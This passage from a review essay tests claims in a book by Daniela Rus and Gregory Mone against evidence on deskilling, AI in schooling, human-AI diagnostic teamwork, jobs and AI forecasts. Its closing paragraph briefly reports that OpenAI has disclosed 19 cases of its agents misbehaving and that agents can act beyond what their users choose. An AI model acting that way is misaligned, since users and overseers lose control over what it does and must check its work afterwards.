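Factors other than AI may explain much of this. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. The patients before and after also differed, and adjusting for age and sex may not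 have removed every difference. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill developed over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less focused without it. If so, they lost vigilance more than ability, and some practice without AI might restore it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommended scheduling such practice in a letter to the journal. They argued that doctors who look less hard for polyps may be using their attention better elsewhere, and that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse. Budzyń and two co-authors replied to the letters, describing their work as hypothesis-generating and calling for proper trials.

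Even if that result were confirmed, it would not settle the question about the glove, because experienced doctors already have the skill they might lose, while a child is still learning to write. Studies of students are more relevant. Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on 52 papers that could test cause and effect for their Stanford review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), which Schwartz reported on in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026). Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand new material than when they used it to produce their work, though neither use helped consistently.

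Several of the studies fit Kean's objection closely. Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. Canadian beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of the result. In an American study, students who mostly had AI draft their essays wrote better ones, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote one without help. But American high-school students who used an interactive AI tool did better than students with a digital textbook, both immediately and several days later, though nobody yet knows whether such gains last.

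Most of these students were at university and all of them were using software, whereas forming letters by hand is a physical skill. Langreo (2026) reported in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning* that the effects of AI can depend on a child's age and the skill being developed. Still, the evidence gives Kean's objection some support and suggests how to design around it. A glove that writes the letter for the child resembles the AI that drafts the essay, while one that guides the first few strokes and then lets go, even if the child gets the letter wrong, would be closer to a tutor. Only a trial in which children later write without the glove could show whether either version helps.

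### A mother's judgement

Rus calls herself a "robot mother", and Kean found the phrase telling because mothers "can't always view their offspring objectively". He was referring to her affection for robots and did not mention her stake in Liquid AI, which could also bias her. The endorsements on Norton's page are not much of a check on her judgement either, because three of the four came from a professor at MIT, a former president of MIT and the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania.

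In her defence, Rus is often the best source on what her machines cannot do, as with the robot in a pill. Kean himself quotes her answer to people who ask when their car will drive them to work: "not for a long time".

Rus's frankness is uneven, though. Her gravest warning is about the very large models that other people build, while the technical remedies she offers come from her own laboratory. She may be partial to her own work, or she may have started building small, explainable networks because the large ones worried her. Her motives can't settle which of her claims are true, but they are a good reason to want her machines tested by people who neither built them nor have a financial stake in them.

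## Testing three disputed claims about teamwork, jobs and the limits of machines

### People working with machines

The excerpt's main evidence that people and machines do better together is the lymph-node experiment. Rus and Mone give error rates of 7.5% for the machines, 3.5% for trained people and 0.5% for the two together, and call this "an 80% improvement in diagnostic accuracy". Going from 3.5% to 0.5% cuts the errors by 86%. If these were ordinary error rates, accuracy would have risen from 96.5% to 99.5%, an improvement of about 3%. The slip doesn't weaken the argument, but the figures also aren't error rates in the ordinary sense, which is a bigger problem.

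The book's figures almost certainly come from Wang, Khosla and colleagues (2016), *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer*. Khosla worked at Rus's laboratory. The team had won a contest to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using scanned slides of tissue. A White House report of October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the results with the same rounding as the book, and both wrongly call the example "radiology". Pathologists examine tissue, whereas radiologists read scans of the body. Rus and Mone may therefore have worked from a retelling rather than from the paper.

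The contest organisers scored each entry by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the entry rates a randomly chosen slide with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen slide without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The software scored 0.925, the pathologist 0.966 and the two combined 0.995. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the book's three figures, allowing for rounding. Wang and colleagues made the same subtraction and called the result an "error rate" before the book did.

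An invented example shows why the label "error rate" is misleading. Suppose software gives two cancerous slides suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy slides 0.6 and 0.1. The cancerous slide scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a cancerous and a healthy slide, so the AUC is 0.75 and the "error rate" is 25%. But the number of wrong diagnoses depends on the cutoff the doctor chooses. If the software flags every slide above 0.5, it misses one cancer and raises one false alarm, so it is wrong on two of the four slides. If it flags every slide above 0.3, its only mistake is one false alarm.

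The experiment was also small, with one pathologist and 130 test slides. *Emerging Technologies for Real‐Time Intraoperative Margin Assessment*, a review that covers the same contest, lists 129 in its summary of the results, 49 with cancer and 80 without. Pairing each cancerous slide with each healthy one gives 3,920 pairs. The pathologist ranked the equivalent of about 132 pairs wrongly, and the combination about 20. A single cancerous slide ranked below every healthy one puts 80 pairs in the wrong order, so as few as two slides could account for the whole improvement.

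The paper also doesn't describe teamwork. Rus and Mone write that the people "enlisted the help of the machines", and that the software prompted the professional to look harder at certain scans. Wang and colleagues describe a pathologist who reviewed the slides independently, and a combination of that pathologist's predictions with the software's. They don't explain how they combined the two, and they don't describe any doctor using the tool. If the pathologist and the software make mistakes on different slides, which is roughly what Wang and colleagues found, a hospital could get a real benefit by averaging their predictions, without any collaboration.

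The excerpt concludes from the separate scores that "the heart still beats the chip." That was true of the system that Wang and colleagues described in June 2016. But the contest ran until that November, and *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) records that a Harvard and MIT system eventually reached 0.994 alone. This was well above the pathologist's score and almost equal to the combined score, more than seven years before the book came out.

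An experiment with the same kind of slide provides better evidence for the book's claim. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role*, a review of AI in pathology, describes the experiment, in which Steiner and colleagues had six pathologists examine 70 slides. Pathologists using the software did better than either the software or the pathologists alone. The experiment compares people alone, AI alone and people actually using the AI, as the claim requires, so Rus and Mone would have done better to cite it.

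In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, however, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments across many tasks and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two did alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better. The lymph-node result fits this pattern, since the pathologist was better than the software to begin with.

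The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers and found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but trailed whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. For example, if a person scores 60 on a test, the AI scores 80 and the two together score 72, the pair has improved on the person's score but fallen short of the AI's. A study that didn't test the AI alone would show only the improvement from 60 to 72, and most studies leave out that test. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the analysis included it.

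Results vary widely around the averages, so many individual teams may do better than either the person or the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. One of its exploratory results favours Rus and Mone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which is close to the book's idea that people and machines should each do what they are good at. It is less like the excerpt's example of the rural doctor, who looks at the same case as the machine and has to decide when to believe it.

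That decision depends on what the doctor already knows. In a study by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, which Zewe (2026) described in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, non-experts and primary care providers diagnosed skin diseases from images, with and without AI. Both groups were generally more accurate with it. The non-experts improved largely because they deferred to the AI. They trusted its written explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. The primary care providers were not misled by wrong advice, and did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, with no explanation. These results support the book's hope for doctors in small practices more than its hope for "all of us". They also challenge the expectation that explanations make AI safer, because an explanation can persuade people without helping them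 notice a mistake. The published account gives no result for the AI alone.

Microsoft, by contrast, has compared people with AI but has not tested the two together. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced that its diagnostic system had solved 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists, and the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) relayed an objection from TechCrunch that hospitals give such hard cases to specialists or teams. The cases were also simulations, so the results did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted. However, Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did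 better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in experiments that included real emergency-department records.

When the machine is this far ahead, adding a doctor may not help. A doctor who caught the system's mistakes would raise the 83%, but one who overruled its correct answers would lower it. Microsoft has arranged a study on real patients with a Boston hospital. The study would be a much better test of Rus and Mone's argument if one group of doctors used the system.

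### Jobs lost and gained

In response to the fear that machines will take people's jobs, Rus contends that computers eliminated 3.5 million jobs between 1980 and 2015 but created 19 million, according to Kean's review in The American Scholar. These numbers closely match an estimate in the McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017), which put the net gain from the personal computer at 15.8 million jobs in the United States since 1980. Most of these were in occupations that use computers, such as financial analyst, inventory manager and call-centre representative, rather than in the computer industry.

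Kean asks, "Perhaps so, but were these good jobs?" A count of jobs can't settle this question, because it gives a financial analyst and a call-centre worker the same weight. We would need to know what the new jobs paid, how secure they were, and how both compared with the jobs that disappeared. The count also depends on which jobs are attributed to the computer. Some of the people now in those occupations would have found other work if the computer had never been invented.

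The figure is also weak evidence in a book about robots because it concerns office computers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots directly in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007, some with many industries that were adopting robots and others with few. To separate the effect of robots from local booms and slumps, they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

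Acemoglu and Restrepo explain this as the balance of two effects. A robot displaces the people who used to do its task. It also makes production cheaper, so firms can sell more and hire people for other tasks. With industrial robots in those years, the displacement effect was larger. These results don't contradict the book's figure, since one technology can reduce employment while another increases it. But they are about robots, the kind of machine that Rus builds, and they indicate a loss of jobs.

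Even a correct figure for net job gains doesn't show who loses. A typist who lost her job at 55 was not compensated when a 25-year-old in another city became a web designer, although the two changes add up to zero jobs lost. Rus accepts that transitions hurt and recommends retraining, which is a better answer to this problem than the 19 million figure because it is aimed at the people who lose their jobs.

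Past gains also don't guarantee future ones. Between 1980 and 2015, computers took over calculating, filing and typing, and people moved into work that computers could not do. That can happen again only if such work still exists and people can learn it before machines do. In its 2016 report, the White House treated it as widely accepted that AI would automate some jobs, but noted debate over whether its economic effects would resemble those of earlier automation. Rus's best counterargument is that people are bad at imagining future jobs. She is right, but machines could also take jobs that nobody has imagined yet.

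US job figures for 2026 show neither the collapse people fear nor the boom the book's history might suggest. Unemployment stood at 4.0% in November, while hiring stalled and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is a small number for an economy of that size over three and a half years. The count is also rough, because a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and a company that only stops hiring junior staff has no layoffs to report.

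The same analysis estimated that construction work connected with data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend. Although the two numbers together look like another net gain, Goldman sees AI weighing on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, and few laid-off graphic designers will move into construction. Some of these jobs are also the kind that earlier computing was credited with creating. Rus told Quanta Magazine in 2024 that social media and cloud computing had led to unforeseen work, and gave designers, artists and content producers as examples.

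### How the forecasts have aged

The excerpt calls general AI "a distant possibility" and gives the example of a chess program that may play at grandmaster strength but can't drive a car or find a cup on a kitchen counter. Many experts had held a similar view. The White House report put the consensus in 2016 at "at least decades". But a chess program no longer represents the most advanced AI well. The leading models of late 2026 are general-purpose, and they can write software, prove theorems and control a simulated body. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the best language model it tested succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The book defines general AI in terms of intellectual tasks, and by that definition "distant" now looks much less plausible.

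Rus has noticed the change. She told Automated in May 2026 that the ability of AI agents to write code and organise information was "absolutely extraordinary". In March 2023, a year before the book came out, she saw Sébastien Bubeck demonstrate GPT-4 at MIT, and she still remembers the talk as stunning.

The forecasts about originality are harder to judge. Rus and Mone predict that there will be no AI Shakespeare and no "Picassobot" that invents a style as new as cubism. No test could settle this, because a style counts as groundbreaking only if other artists and the public take it up. But the excerpt's list of feats that "will remain the work of people" also includes an elegant equation that reduces a law of nature to a few variables, and there is some evidence to check this forecast against. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how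 sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The result implies two other central conjectures in the same branch of mathematics.

A proof is not a law of nature, and people had posed the problem, so Rus and Mone could still argue that the deepest originality lies in choosing what to ask. But that would reserve much less for people than the excerpt does, and Rus's own group is working on automating some of the rest. She told Automated about a system that might become "an AI engineer". A person asks in ordinary language for a robot that can, for example, operate a syringe. The system works out that the robot must hold the barrel and push the plunger, invents mechanisms for both, tests them in a simulator and improves the design. She said this could in principle take hours, where people used to need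 months or even years.

Rus's caution has held up better on physical machines, which are her specialty. Her answer to people who want their car to drive them to work was "not for a long time". Passengers in some cities can already make the trip in a driverless taxi, so she is right only if "their car" means one they own and can use anywhere. In May 2026 she said that such cars still had "a long way to go". The difficulty is the "long tail", the endless supply of rare situations a car must handle, such as heavy snow or drivers who ignore the rules. She said Waymo offered no rides in Boston because of the weather and the way Bostonians drive. Her colleagues at MIT have a possible remedy for the snow, a radar under the car that recognises the road by the texture of the soil beneath it, but it is not yet in any commercial product.

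In the same interview, Rus explained her doubts about humanoid robots by distinguishing a constrained factory from a place built around people. Later news fits that distinction. In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reported that a humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is impressive for a proof of concept. A 4% failure rate is tolerable where a dropped part delays work by a few seconds, but it would be alarming in a robot that helps an old man out of the bath. A home also presents a robot with requests and objects that nobody prepared it for, as when one nearly watered a friend's shoes.

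When people ask when the robots are taking over the world, Rus answers "never". No takeover has refuted that, but nothing that happened by 2026 could confirm it. Her reason is that robots and AI are tools, and that people decide what happens with them. However, AI agents do not always do only what their users choose. OpenAI has by now published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). These cases are a long way from a robot uprising, and people can still decide whether to build such agents and how much to let them do. But unlike a hammer, an AI agent can act while its user is away, so the user has to check what it did.
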